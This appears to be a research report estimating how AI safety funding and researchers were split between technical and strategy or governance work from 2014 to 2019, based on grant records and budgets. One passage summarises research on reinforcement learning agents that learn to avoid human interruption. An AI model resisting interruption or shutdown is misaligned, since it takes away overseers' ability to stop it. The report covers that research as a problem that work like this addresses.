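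CSET's share also depends on when one counts the money. Open Philanthropy made the award in January 2019, so an even schedule would give CSET $11 million that year and $44 million from 2020 to 2023. Counting only the first $11 million lowers governance's share of the period from 43–79% to 22–64%. But the schedule may not have been even. In January 2021, less than halfway through the five years, Open Philanthropy added $8 million to the original support, which could mean that CSET was growing faster than planned. A new think tank is still unlikely to spend a fifth of a five-year budget in its first year, when it is hiring most of its staff.

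The labels in Open Philanthropy's records can also mislead anyone who adds up its grants by subject. *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* found 107 grants under AI risk on the foundation's website, but only three with that label in its downloadable file. Grants to the same recipient can also have different labels. Open Philanthropy filed its grant for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 round under AI risk, but its later general support for the institute under global catastrophic risks. It likewise filed FHI's 2017 grant under AI risk and its 2018 award under global catastrophic risks. A search limited to AI risk would miss the largest award to FHI, which did most of the field's early strategy work.

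### Whether CSET belongs in AI safety

Open Philanthropy paid for CSET out of its programme on risks from advanced AI. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that governments will increasingly act on AI, through funding and regulation, and that good advice could greatly affect how well they do so. The foundation worried that national security officials were too focused on keeping a technological lead. A lead does not prevent accidents or what Danzig calls emergent effects, which arise from a whole system rather than any one part. Danzig's example is the First World War, which he sees as a consequence of how states adapted to new technology. For AI, the foundation had in mind arms races and countries striking first for fear of losing their weapons.

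Some of CSET's founders came from the community that worked on strategy research. Helen Toner, its director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI as an affiliate of FHI's governance centre. Jason Matheny, who led CSET, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. Open Philanthropy thought him unusually attentive to risks from new technology, and said it would have to reconsider its support for CSET if he left.

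CSET clearly counts as governance under Muehlhauser's definition, which includes work that reduces the risk of catastrophe from AI whether or not the people doing it have that aim. He also lists CSET's newsletter among the work he suspects has very slightly improved the odds of a good outcome.

The argument against counting CSET is based on its goals. It planned to assess technology in countries that interest US policymakers, write briefings with practical options, and train people for policy jobs. Its founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science, a data scientist who had worked at the Department of Homeland Security, and a former chief judge of the military appeals court. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* describes CSET's purpose as analysing what emerging technologies mean for national security, and does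 not mention catastrophic risk.

One of CSET's early programmes mixed the two purposes. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a $2 million grant in November 2019 for research on AI and cybersecurity. The programme was to begin with an introduction to the subject, AI in cyberattacks, AI in defence against them, and the risk of accidents in cyber operations. The work on accidents is close to what Open Philanthropy wanted from CSET. The rest is ordinary security policy, which the Hewlett Foundation could support without any view about superintelligence.

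Farquhar would probably have left CSET out, because the 2017 estimate covered only groups working explicitly on superintelligence and excluded near-term policy. Under that rule, CSET was a security think tank that the foundation hoped would also reduce existential risk. The foundation thought the grant might be premature, because the dangers of advanced AI were still speculative, and that it might do harm by drawing regulators' attention too early.

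Both classifications are reasonable for different purposes. CSET belongs in an account of what Open Philanthropy spent to reduce risks from AI, but it fits poorly in an account of what the early AI safety community worked on, because most of its research was on security policy and it opened only in the last year of the period. A governance share that includes all $55 million mainly reflects one funder's plans for the 2020s. The range without CSET describes the early field better, and excluding OpenAI as well improves it further.

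### The Future of Life Institute's two rounds

The Future of Life Institute's grants are easier to classify because most went to single projects with a stated topic. Its 2015 round awarded about $7.1 million to 37 teams. Open Philanthropy provided $1.186 million of this, partly so that the institute could fund more of the proposals and partly to support what it called the first formal request for proposals in the field. It was pleased with the range of projects, which included research on giving AI systems human values, managing the economic effects of AI and controlling autonomous weapons.

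The strategy centre at FHI received $1.5 million, or 21% of the round. The eight smaller strategy projects that Farquhar lists cost $0.3 million in 2016. If all of that came from the round's first payments, which were 37% of the awards, the eight projects were awarded about $0.8 million. On that estimate, they and the centre received about a third of the round, which is the non-technical share. Including the three awards that Farquhar omitted, on liability, autonomous weapons and the future of work, raises this share to 37%. Counting Harvard's mechanism design project as technical research lowers it by about three percentage points.

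A third is just inside the range Muehlhauser gave for Open Philanthropy's contribution, so the two ways of counting roughly agree. They need not match exactly, because the foundation funded proposals that would otherwise have been turned down, and these may have had a different mix of topics from the rest.

The Future of Life Institute's second grant round was smaller and more technical than its first. According to the institute's *Making a Difference* (2018), 181 teams requested $47 million, and ten received a total of $2 million, donated by Elon Musk. The institute had asked for technical research "or other projects" that would help make AI beneficial, which allowed strategy work but didn't emphasize it.

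| Recipient | Project | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe, Yale | Governance of AI Programme | $276,000 |
| Marcus Hutter, Australian National University | The control problem for universal AI | $276,000 |
| Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | Safe learning and verification of human-AI systems | $250,000 |
| Owain Evans, Oxford | Factored cognition | $225,000 |
| The Anh Han, Teesside | Incentives to comply with safety agreements in an AI race | $224,747 |
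| José Hernández-Orallo, Cambridge | Paradigms of general AI and their risks | $220,000 |
| Peter Stone, Texas | Teamwork and moral feedback for safe robots | $200,000 |
| Josh Tenenbaum, MIT | Reverse engineering fair cooperation | $150,000 |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | Value alignment and learning from several agents | $100,000 |
| James Miller, Smith College | A guide to utility functions | $78,289 |

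Dafoe's programme received 14% of the money. Han's project, on how to keep competing developers to a safety agreement, was also non-technical and brings the non-technical share to 25%. Hernández-Orallo's project is hard to classify because a study of the forms that general AI might take could help forecasters as much as engineers. Counting it would raise the share to 36%. The other seven projects were technical.

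The most defensible figures are therefore about a third for 2015 and a quarter for 2018. These are close to Farquhar's share for the whole field and far below the shares that include CSET. In both rounds, the largest non-technical award went to work associated with FHI, because Dafoe's programme was based there even though the institute listed him at Yale. Dafoe's work also received two grants from Open Philanthropy and part of FHI's 2018 award. His own grants are in Muehlhauser's top band, but his programme's share of the FHI award is in the lowest. The same group's spending can therefore be classified as almost all governance or mostly something else, depending on which grant paid for it.

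The rounds overlap with other records, so adding their totals to Open Philanthropy's would count some money twice. The $7.1 million for the 2015 round already includes $1.186 million from Open Philanthropy, and counting that again would overstate the round by 17%.

### Grants from all funders

The 2026 dataset that supplies Open Philanthropy's annual totals also lists individual grants, including those from other funders. The grants recorded for 2014–2019 total about $128 million, nearly all from philanthropists. CSET received 43% of that amount and OpenAI 23%, leaving about $43 million for everything else. Under Muehlhauser's bands, the governance portion of these two grants equals 47% to 64% of the $128 million. The same two decisions that determine governance's share of Open Philanthropy's spending therefore largely determine its share of all recorded grants.

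The dataset records only $0.4 million for governance in 2018. The Future of Life Institute's awards to Dafoe and Han alone come to $0.5 million, so the figure must omit at least part of that round. Larger amounts are missing because the dataset gives each grant a single subject. FHI's $12.25 million was for AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy together, so none of it is counted as governance. Under Muehlhauser's band, as much as $4.3 million of it could have been for governance, more than ten times the recorded total for the year.

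Starting from 2018 also makes later growth look larger. The dataset's compiler reports that governance funding grew about 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. But the 2023 figure is two-thirds lower than the $55 million committed in 2019, the year of CSET's grant.

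## What the strategy and forecasting groups' own records show

FHI accounts for most of the strategy spending in Farquhar's estimate, and its largest grant paid for AI, biosecurity and macrostrategy together. Any figure for non-technical work therefore depends on how FHI spent its money. FHI's reports do not divide its budget by subject, but they give its main sources of income and describe its researchers' work, which is enough to estimate a rough division.

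### FHI's income

Anders Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gives the institute's main sources of income. Sandberg worked there for most of its existence.

| Source | Years | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, future technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
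| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | by 2017 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy, general support | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy, global catastrophic risks | 2018 | up to £13.4 million |

Sandberg attributes 60% of the income for 2005–2016 to the Martin School, 20% to Amlin and 20% to private donors. The first four rows of the table give almost the same proportions, so Sandberg's figures must leave out the awards from the Future of Life Institute and the European Research Council. Including those awards lowers the Martin School's share to under 40%.

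Little of the early money was specifically for AI. The Martin School's second grant was for research on long-range technological change. Amlin funded research on whether insurers that rely on the same few catastrophe models might all fail together. If funding is spread evenly over the years it covered, FHI's income in 2014 was about $1.3 million, including about $0.4 million from Amlin. Farquhar lists $0.8 million for FHI that year, which is close to the total without Amlin's money, and so probably left out the insurance research.

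FHI's income rose after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Most of the money it received from the Future of Life Institute was $1.5 million for the strategy centre it ran with Cambridge. The European Research Council funded work on decision-making under radical uncertainty, which is macrostrategy but only partly about AI.

Open Philanthropy granted FHI £1.62 million in 2017. According to Open Philanthropy, FHI planned to put £1 million of this into its reserves and spend the rest on junior staff. The reserves would let FHI offer people jobs before it knew whether a particular academic grant would come through. Counting the whole grant as 2017 spending therefore overstates FHI's spending that year by more than £1 million.

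Open Philanthropy also put FHI's spending at around £1 million a year, or $1.2 million at the exchange rate it used for the grant. Farquhar gives the same dollar figure for FHI and its strategy centre in 2016, but counted all of it as AI strategy. Some of the money paid for technical research, biosecurity and other subjects, including the search for alien civilisations.

### FHI's technical research

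The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, so its technical research began before 2014. By 2016, FHI researchers had weekly meetings with DeepMind researchers and a monthly seminar that alternated between Oxford and London, according to FHI's *Annual Review 2016*.

One product of this collaboration was *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. It concerns a reinforcement learning agent that people sometimes need to stop. If interruptions reduce the agent's reward, it may learn to avoid them. The paper gives a method that lets certain kinds of agent keep learning their task without learning anything from the interruptions.

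Owain Evans led more experimental work. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Evans and three colleagues had a person watch an agent learn to play Atari games and block any action that would lead to a catastrophe. They then trained a second program to imitate the person's blocking, so that the person could stop watching. They concluded that the method would not scale to harder problems.

FHI also did theoretical research. Leike, then a research associate there, worked with two MIRI researchers on an old problem in game theory, which is how players who are learning about each other can each start with beliefs that allow for the other's actual strategy. In 2018, Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that one cannot work out people's values from their behaviour alone. The same behaviour fits any set of values if one assumes suitable mistakes in pursuing them, and preferring the simplest explanation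 does not help.

Some work fits both categories. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that developers will build many AI services for separate tasks and have little need for a single agent with goals of its own. This is both a forecast about the industry and a proposal for designing safe systems.

The best evidence on the balance between technical and strategy work is an update from the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) on the first three months of that year. It describes the work of eleven researchers, seven under macrostrategy and AI strategy, three under AI safety and one under biosecurity. If they all cost the same, 27% of FHI's research spending was technical, close to the quarter used above as an illustration. One of the three AI safety researchers is Evans, whose grant Farquhar had already counted as technical. Leaving Evans out to avoid counting the grant twice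 lowers the technical share to a fifth.

With these proportions, strategy's share of the field's 2016 spending falls from 23% to between 16% and 19%, depending on how one counts Evans and the biosecurity researcher. The update's headings are only approximate. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, listed under strategy, was writing papers on biosecurity, and Toby Ord was finishing one on why no one has found evidence of alien life.

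AI strategy in the narrow sense was a smaller part of FHI's work. Of the seven people in the strategy group, Bostrom and Miles Brundage worked mainly on AI, and Cotton-Barratt did so part of the time. If two or three people out of eleven worked on AI strategy, their share of the £1.3 million that FHI expected to spend in 2017 would be about $0.3–0.5 million. The rest of the group, including Farquhar, worked on macrostrategy. Farquhar had moved to FHI and was advising the Finnish government on existential risk.

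### What became of the 2018 award

Sandberg describes the donation behind the 2018 award as the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and says "a large part" of it stayed unspent. Open Philanthropy committed $12.25 million, roughly 70% of the award's maximum.

Sandberg blames the faculty, which had too few administrators to handle the hiring and froze it in 2020. FHI's staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", the 308 emails they had to read and write to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Sandberg is not a neutral witness, since the faculty eventually closed the institute. The freeze also came after 2019, but a shortage of administrators would have slowed hiring from the start.

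The award's training programme, the Research Scholars Programme, is hard to classify as AI spending because it gave young researchers two years at FHI to learn from and contribute to its work as a whole. A late-2018 review for donors reports the award as "$13.4m" and mostly for AI safety. The currency is wrong, and it is doubtful that most of the money was for AI safety, because the award also funded biosecurity and the scholars.

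Half of the award's three years had passed by the end of 2019, so FHI would have spent about $6.1 million of the committed money if it spent at an even rate. Based on Muehlhauser's estimate, at most 35% of that, or $2.1 million, would have gone to AI governance.

Estimating from the size of FHI's governance team gives a lower figure. The team had the equivalent of six or seven full-time staff in 2018 and eight or nine in 2019. If FHI had about 15 people on its payroll when it was spending £1 million a year, each cost about £67,000. At that rate, the team cost $1.0 million from July 2018 to the end of 2019. A grant from the Future of Life Institute covered $276,000 of that, leaving about $0.7 million.

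The award therefore probably supplied between $0.7 million and $2.1 million for AI governance within the period, or 6–17% of the amount committed. The lower end seems more likely, given how much money FHI left unspent. Counting macrostrategy research on AI, such as Bostrom's, would raise both figures.

### The Governance of AI Program

FHI's governance team started as a group on the global politics of AI that Allan Dafoe of Yale and Carrick Flynn of FHI set up in 2016. The group was largely unpaid, with eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. Dafoe joined FHI in 2017, and at the end of that year FHI announced the Governance of AI Program (GovAI), with Bostrom and Dafoe as directors (Future of Humanity Institute, 2018). The program planned to follow current uses of AI in politics, justice and the economy, but focus on more advanced systems.

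In its report on 2018, GovAI lists FHI's award from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute's grant and a further $250,000 for work with the political scientist Baobao Zhang. It also thanks the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. The report does not include a budget, so the estimate from staff costs is the best available.

Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) was the kind of guide to strategy that readers of Farquhar's estimate had asked for. It sets out the questions Dafoe thought might be pivotal and points newcomers to the literature on them.

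Most of the other work that GovAI highlights for 2018 was also conceptual. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks whether some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world first became much better at policing itself. He also wrote a paper with Dafoe and Flynn on what policymakers should value if superintelligence is possible. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which began with a workshop of more than thirty experts, surveys how criminals and governments could misuse AI.

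Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe built simple mathematical models of conflict to study whether AI would favour attackers or defenders. In their model of cyber conflict, both sides search the same software for flaws. When both spend little on the search, increases by both sides help the attacker, who needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. As their spending grows, the defender eventually finds and repairs nearly all the flaws, and further increases help the defence. They found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a thinly spread army leaves gaps in its line. If AI mainly makes existing methods of attack and defence cheaper, its effect may therefore depend on how much each side already invests.

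Only two of the ten works in the 2018 list are based on data their authors collected. One is a survey of machine-learning researchers that GovAI shared with AI Impacts. The other is Jeffrey Ding's report on Chinese AI policy, which includes an index for comparing countries' potential in AI.

GovAI's work in 2019 included more evidence about institutions and the public. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans with the polling company YouGov. An overwhelming majority thought AI needed careful management, but respondents disagreed about how to regulate particular uses, such as facial recognition and autonomous weapons. They rated nearly every possible problem with AI as about equally important, so it is hard to infer from the survey which problems the public would want governments to tackle first.

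GovAI's next annual report lists other studies from that year that used history. In her doctoral thesis, Jade Leung traced how control over aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography shifted as each matured, and considered what this implies for AI. Leung, Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer argued from past cases that export controls are usually a poor tool for a technology with both civilian and military uses. Peter Cihon examined how international standards bodies might spread safe practices among AI developers.

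GovAI also made its own proposals, the best known of which is the "windfall clause". Under it, AI companies would promise to give away a substantial part of their profits if those profits ever became an extremely large share of the world economy. The clause would be a contract rather than a tax, so a company could adopt it without waiting for a government.

In 2019 more than 250 people applied for the five places on GovAI's summer fellowship. This is evidence against the idea that strategy spending lagged because few people wanted to do the work. Farquhar, however, attributed the lag to training, and Sandberg's experience supports that explanation. Sandberg recalls that FHI's job advertisements attracted many applicants, but that these applicants were often "too focused on narrow topics". FHI tried to produce better applicants through its Research Scholars Programme.

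### AI Impacts and the 2016 survey

AI Impacts published little about its finances after its first grants, but it gave some figures to someone who wrote annual reviews for donors. The table combines these figures with the early grants.

| Year | AI Impacts' finances |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Received $58,000 from the Future of Life Institute and FHI |
| 2016 | Received $32,000 from Open Philanthropy |
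| 2017 | Budget of about $60,000 |
| 2018 | Spent about $90,000 |
| 2019 | Spent $316,398 |

AI Impacts' spending more than tripled in 2019, when it expanded from the two part-time employees it had in 2018. It was still tiny compared with MIRI, which handled its money. The roughly $4.3 million that MIRI (2018) reported raising that year excludes donations earmarked for AI Impacts. Anyone using MIRI's accounts would need to check whether the accounts also exclude those donations, to avoid counting some forecasting money as technical research.

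To forecast AI progress, AI Impacts gathered data on the price of computing power and the rate at which algorithms improved. It also searched the history of technology for sudden jumps ahead of the previous trend, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, to see how often progress is abrupt. Frequent jumps would make it more plausible that advanced AI could arrive with little warning. Grace also examined eleven arguments that AI in particular would advance abruptly, and found most of them unconvincing.

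Other projects compared machines with brains. Grace estimated in 2018 that there was a 30% chance that hardware as powerful as a human brain already cost no more than a human worker, and a 45% chance that it would by 2040. A colleague, Tegan McCaslin, measured the total length of the brain's nerve fibres. Forecasters usually compare brains with computers by the number of calculations per second, which ignores the capacity needed to move information.

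The best-known project was the 2016 survey, which Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran with Dafoe, Zhang and Evans. They wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 21% replied. Some respondents gave the probability that machines would outdo people at every task within 10, 20 and 50 years. Others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The team fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves to get the 45-year figure.

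That average combines very different forecasts. Researchers from Asia put the 50% mark 30 years away, and those from North America put it 74 years away. This gap and the much later dates that respondents gave for automating every occupation suggest that many had no settled view. Researchers with strong opinions about the future of AI may also have been more willing to reply.

Sandberg thinks that such surveys mainly show how little consensus there is, and that there is good reason to doubt experts' forecasts. Repeat surveys in 2022 and 2023 produced earlier dates, so the 2016 answers were not a stable estimate. The survey was more useful as a record of opinion. Most respondents found the argument for catastrophic risk at least somewhat plausible, evidence that concern extended well beyond MIRI and FHI. Most also doubted that anyone could do much about the problem yet.

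The survey was the 16th most discussed academic paper of 2017 in any field, according to the research-tracking company Altmetric. AI Impacts' whole budget that year was about $60,000, although the other authors' employers also paid for some of the work. The paper was AI Impacts' main achievement of 2017, and FHI and GovAI also list it among their publications, so adding up each group's publications would count it three times.

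### The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Cambridge centres

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011, was the smallest of the groups that studied several kinds of catastrophe. It spent about $117,000 in 2017, after grants from the US Department of Homeland Security had ended. It spent about $140,000 in 2018, when Baum was its only full-time researcher, and $250,000 in 2019.

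GCRI's AI research was all non-technical. In 2017 Baum published a survey of every project he could find that aimed to build general AI, with notes on each one's attitude to safety. In 2018 he wrote about how companies might encourage scepticism about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as other industries had done about their own risks. GCRI also studied nuclear war, asteroids and nanotechnology. The donor reviews for 2018 and 2019 describe twelve papers, four of them mainly about AI, so perhaps a third of the budget went to AI.

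The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge had more money and worked on an even wider range of topics. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been FHI's administrator. CSER spent £789,000 in the 2017–18 academic year and £801,000 in 2018–19. The reviewer estimated that a bit less than half of its budget went to work on risks from AI.

CSER helped organise the workshop behind *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and produced a version of the strategy game *Civilization V* in which players can develop superintelligence and lose control of it. Its researchers also wrote about climate negotiations, animal feed and debts left by the 2011 earthquake in Japan. A bit less than half of CSER's budget is about $0.5 million a year, which is more than AI Impacts and GCRI together spent on AI in either 2018 or 2019.

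The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge, began work in 2016 with a grant of £10 million over ten years. Unlike CSER, it studied only AI, but most of its research was on near-term questions, such as what to do when principles like fairness and accuracy conflict. Including its grant, which averaged £1 million a year, could noticeably change the non-technical share of spending, but only if the definition covers near-term ethics and policy.

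### Budgets for 2018 and 2019

The donor reviews contain enough figures to compare the main non-profit and university groups in 2018 and 2019. Most of these came from the groups themselves, and the 2019 figures date from December, before the year had ended.

FHI is the main exception, because it did not give the reviews a budget. It had about 24 people in 2016, including unpaid associates, and around 40 paid staff at its peak just before the pandemic. Scaling up its 2016 spending in proportion to its paid staff gives an estimate of £1.7–2.7 million for 2019, depending on how many of the 24 were paid. The midpoint between this estimate and the 2017 figure of £1.3 million gives £1.5–2.0 million for 2018.

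The table assumes that a quarter of FHI's spending was technical and 45% to 64% was non-technical, with the rest going to biosecurity and other subjects. The 64% is the share of researchers who were in the strategy group in early 2017. The 45% is a guess that allows for the growth of biosecurity and the Research Scholars Programme. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Group | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
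| **Technical** | | |
| MIRI | 3.75 | 6.00 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 1.45 | 2.00 |
| Ought | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| FHI, technical part | 0.5–0.7 | 0.6–0.9 |
| **Non-technical** | | |
| FHI, non-technical part | 0.9–1.7 | 1.0–2.2 |
| CSER, AI part | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AI Impacts | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| GCRI, AI part | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| **Non-technical share** | **20–27%** | **17–24%** |

Ought, a San Francisco non-profit founded in 2018, tested whether groups of people could answer hard questions by breaking them into small pieces, as a model for how people might supervise powerful AI.

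Farquhar's 2016 figures are comparable with these shares only if we remove companies, outreach and ethics and count 27% of FHI's work as technical. Strategy's share for 2016 is then 26%. The non-technical share was therefore about the same in 2018 as in 2016, and probably a little lower in 2019 unless FHI's budget was near the top of its range.

MIRI was the main reason for any fall. Its spending rose from $1.9 million in 2017 to $6 million in 2019, an increase larger than total non-technical spending in either 2018 or 2019. In late 2018, it had planned to spend about $4.8 million in 2019. Much of the increase went on recruitment. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports that MIRI had added three research staff and expected to make six to eight hires by the end of 2019. MIRI had also considered buying an office, so some of the increase may not have paid for research.

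The comparison's largest omission is the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, which published no budgets of their own. At Farquhar's cost of $300,000 per researcher per year, every ten researchers on those teams add $3 million a year to the technical total. The comparison also leaves out university researchers outside the listed groups, which probably makes the non-technical share look too high.

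Other omissions make the share look too low. The Effective Altruism Foundation spent $0.84 million in 2018 and $1.13 million in 2019, much of it on research into how advanced AI might cause suffering on a vast scale, though some went to fundraising and outreach. An AI policy group at the University of California, Los Angeles started in 2017 with $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy. CSET opened in 2019 and did not publish its spending for that year, so the $5 million below is only an illustration.

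| Groups included | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the table of budgets | 20–27% | 17–24% |
| Also ten company researchers | 14–20% | 13–19% |
| Also twenty company researchers | 11–16% | 11–16% |
| Also the Leverhulme Centre and the Effective Altruism Foundation, but no companies | 37–41% | 31–36% |
| Also $5 million for CSET, but no companies | not yet open | 42–45% |

The result depends more on which groups are counted than on the uncertainty about FHI. Farquhar's rule includes companies and excludes near-term policy. Under that rule, non-technical work received between 10% and 20% of spending in both years, assuming the companies had between ten and twenty safety researchers. Its share could exceed 40% only if CSET or nearly all the near-term research at Cambridge is counted.

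## How many people worked on strategy and on technical research

In 2019, non-technical work accounted for roughly twice as large a share of the field's researchers as of its spending. Most strategy researchers worked for universities or very small non-profits, where employing someone for a year cost far less than at a company or at MIRI.

No one kept a full staff list for these years. The estimates below are for the end of 2014, 2016 and 2019. They come from the organisations' own headcounts where those exist, and otherwise from dividing a budget by the likely cost of a researcher.

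### Whom to count

The estimates include researchers, and doctoral students if an organisation lists them as core staff. They leave out office staff, unpaid affiliates and summer fellows. People who split their time count as fractions where the sources give enough detail.

FHI's governance team shows how much these rules matter. In 2018, GovAI had five full-time researchers and 1.5 FTEs of project management, shared between Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung. In 2019, GovAI had seven core researchers, 16 affiliates and collaborators, and five summer fellows. If project management stayed the same, the team's size in 2019 could be any of these figures:

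| Who counts | GovAI in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Core researchers | 7 |
| Also project managers | 8.5 |
| Also affiliates and collaborators | 24.5 |
| Also summer fellows | 29.5 |

The last two rows count people who spent only part of the year working for GovAI. If the fellowship lasted three months, for example, the five fellows together amounted to 1.25 FTEs. Even the project managers are hard to classify, because Leung was also finishing her doctoral thesis.

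Affiliates often have another employer. GovAI's list of 2019 publications shows Remco Zwetsloot as affiliated with both GovAI and CSET, and Miles Brundage with both GovAI and OpenAI. Anyone adding up staff pages would count each of them twice. Someone who assumed that everyone working on safety at OpenAI did technical research could count Brundage once as a strategy researcher and once as a technical researcher.

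AI Watch, a website that has tracked people and organisations in AI safety since October 2017, has looser rules for inclusion and so lists more people. Its developer, Issa Rice, looks for original public work on the subject, which can be as little as a couple of blog posts, and also adds office managers. For organisations that study several kinds of catastrophe, Rice tries to pick out the people who work on AI, but adds everyone if that proves impossible. Adding everyone at FHI or CSER would count biologists and climate researchers as AI strategists. The site also lacks many start and end dates, so it cannot give a reliable headcount for a particular year.

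### The end of 2014 and the end of 2016

MIRI had three researchers at the end of 2014: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares. FHI's number is less certain. Sandberg recalls only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in the institute's first years, but gives no figure for 2014. Farquhar lists $0.8 million for FHI that year, enough for seven people if each cost about £67,000, as in early 2017. Roughly three-quarters of the people on FHI's payroll in 2017 were researchers, and the same share in 2014 would mean about five.

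Two of the five were probably Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, whom FHI had hired for technical safety. That leaves three people on macrostrategy, compared with five on technical research at the two institutes. So 38% of the researchers did non-technical work, or 44% after adding one person for GCRI and the newly founded AI Impacts combined. With so few people, moving one researcher between categories changes the share by more than ten percentage points.

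MIRI doubled its research team in 2015. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant joined between March and December, while Soares moved to a role outside research. Growth then slowed, and according to Farquhar's post for AI Impacts, MIRI had seven research fellows at the end of 2016. It was still the largest research group in the field. DeepMind had three or four full-time equivalents working on technical safety, and OpenAI and Google Brain each had between 0.5 and 1.5.

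In December 2015, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was hiring for both technical and strategy research. *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI* lists one research post on the "control problem", for someone with a background in a subject such as computer science or mathematics, and another at the strategy centre, for someone who could assess the social, economic and strategic effects of AI. FHI grew by a third in 2016, adding researchers and operations staff. In early 2017, it had seven researchers on macrostrategy and AI strategy, three on AI safety and one on biosecurity.

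Together, these groups had 14 to 17 technical researchers at the end of 2016. FHI had seven strategists, and AI Impacts and GCRI together had about one full-time equivalent, so about eight of the 22 to 25 researchers (32–36%) were non-technical.

University researchers are missing from this total because nobody counted them. Farquhar assigned $1.22 million to technical research at universities in 2016, and $0.3 million to small strategy projects, including those at AI Impacts and GCRI. At $100,000 per person, that money would have paid for about 12 technical and three non-technical researchers. Including them lowers the non-technical share to 26–28%. If the grants mostly paid for students at $50,000 each, the share would be about 25%, so the assumed cost per person has little effect on the share.

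The largely unpaid group that Dafoe and Flynn set up in 2016 can change the non-technical share much more. Counting its eleven research members as full researchers raises the share, excluding universities, from about a third to more than half, and counting its thirty or more volunteers as well raises it to about three-quarters. But if the eleven members each gave a tenth of their time, together they did the work of about one full-time researcher, and the share barely changes.

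Later estimates support the technical figures. One from 2022 put the number of full-time technical safety researchers in 2017 at about 30, compared with this report's figure of 26–29, including universities, for the end of 2016.

A model published in 2025 gave about 50 people for 2015, but it used each organisation's 2025 staff numbers for every year since its founding. It therefore included 30 safety researchers at DeepMind from 2010, when the company was founded. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 people then, and the model's author agreed that 50 was too high.

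### The end of 2019

FHI's staff peaked at around 40 shortly before the pandemic, and Sandberg says its offices were most crowded in October 2019. The institute had been preparing for growth since at least mid-2017, when it secured 50% more office space, according to its *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017).

If the proportion of researchers was the same as in early 2017, 29 of the 40 did research. Dividing them in the same way as FHI's 2019 budget gives eight technical researchers and 13 to 19 non-technical ones, including the seven core researchers at GovAI.

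Spending is the only guide to how many people worked at the smaller non-technical groups. AI Impacts, GCRI's work on AI and CSER's work on AI cost about $0.9 million in 2019. At $110,000 per researcher, roughly what FHI spent, that would have paid for about eight people.

OpenAI also had some non-technical researchers by then. Brundage, Amanda Askell and Jack Clark wrote a 2019 post for OpenAI's blog on why AI developers need to cooperate on safety. They probably had other duties, so they appear in the table below as one to three FTEs.

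The technical teams are harder to count. MIRI had seven research fellows in 2016, reported three new research staff at the end of 2018 and expected to hire six to eight people by the end of 2019. It therefore had between 10 and 18 researchers, ignoring departures and any hires in 2017. The Center for Human-Compatible AI and Ought spent about $3 million between them, enough for 15 to 20 people at $150,000–200,000 each. For companies, the estimate assumes 10 to 20 researchers, as in the budget calculations.

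| Researchers | End of 2014 | End of 2016 | End of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | | | |
| MIRI | 3 | 7 | 10–18 |
| Companies | 0 | 4–7 | 10–20 |
| FHI, technical | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI and Ought | 0 | 0 | 15–20 |
| Total | 5 | 14–17 | 43–66 |
| **Non-technical** | | | |
| FHI, non-technical | 3 | 7 | 13–19 |
| Other groups | 0–1 | 1 | 9–11 |
| Total | 3–4 | 8 | 22–30 |
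| **Non-technical share** | **38–44%** | **32–36%** | **25–41%** |

The table lists no staff for the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016 because the center had just opened. The table also leaves out other university researchers, so the non-technical shares for 2016 and 2019 are probably somewhat too high.

A 2020 press report put the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety at about 50, which is within the range for 2019. Using that figure narrows the estimate of the non-technical share to 31–38%. The share may therefore have been the same in 2019 as in 2016, and any apparent fall since 2014 could be due to the uncertainty about FHI.

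Counting CSET would change the result for 2019. GovAI's publication list includes two CSET reports on AI workers in the United States, which name five CSET authors. With Jason Matheny, Helen Toner and three other members of the founding team, that makes at least ten staff. If CSET spent $5 million in 2019 and each person cost $200,000, it had 25 staff.

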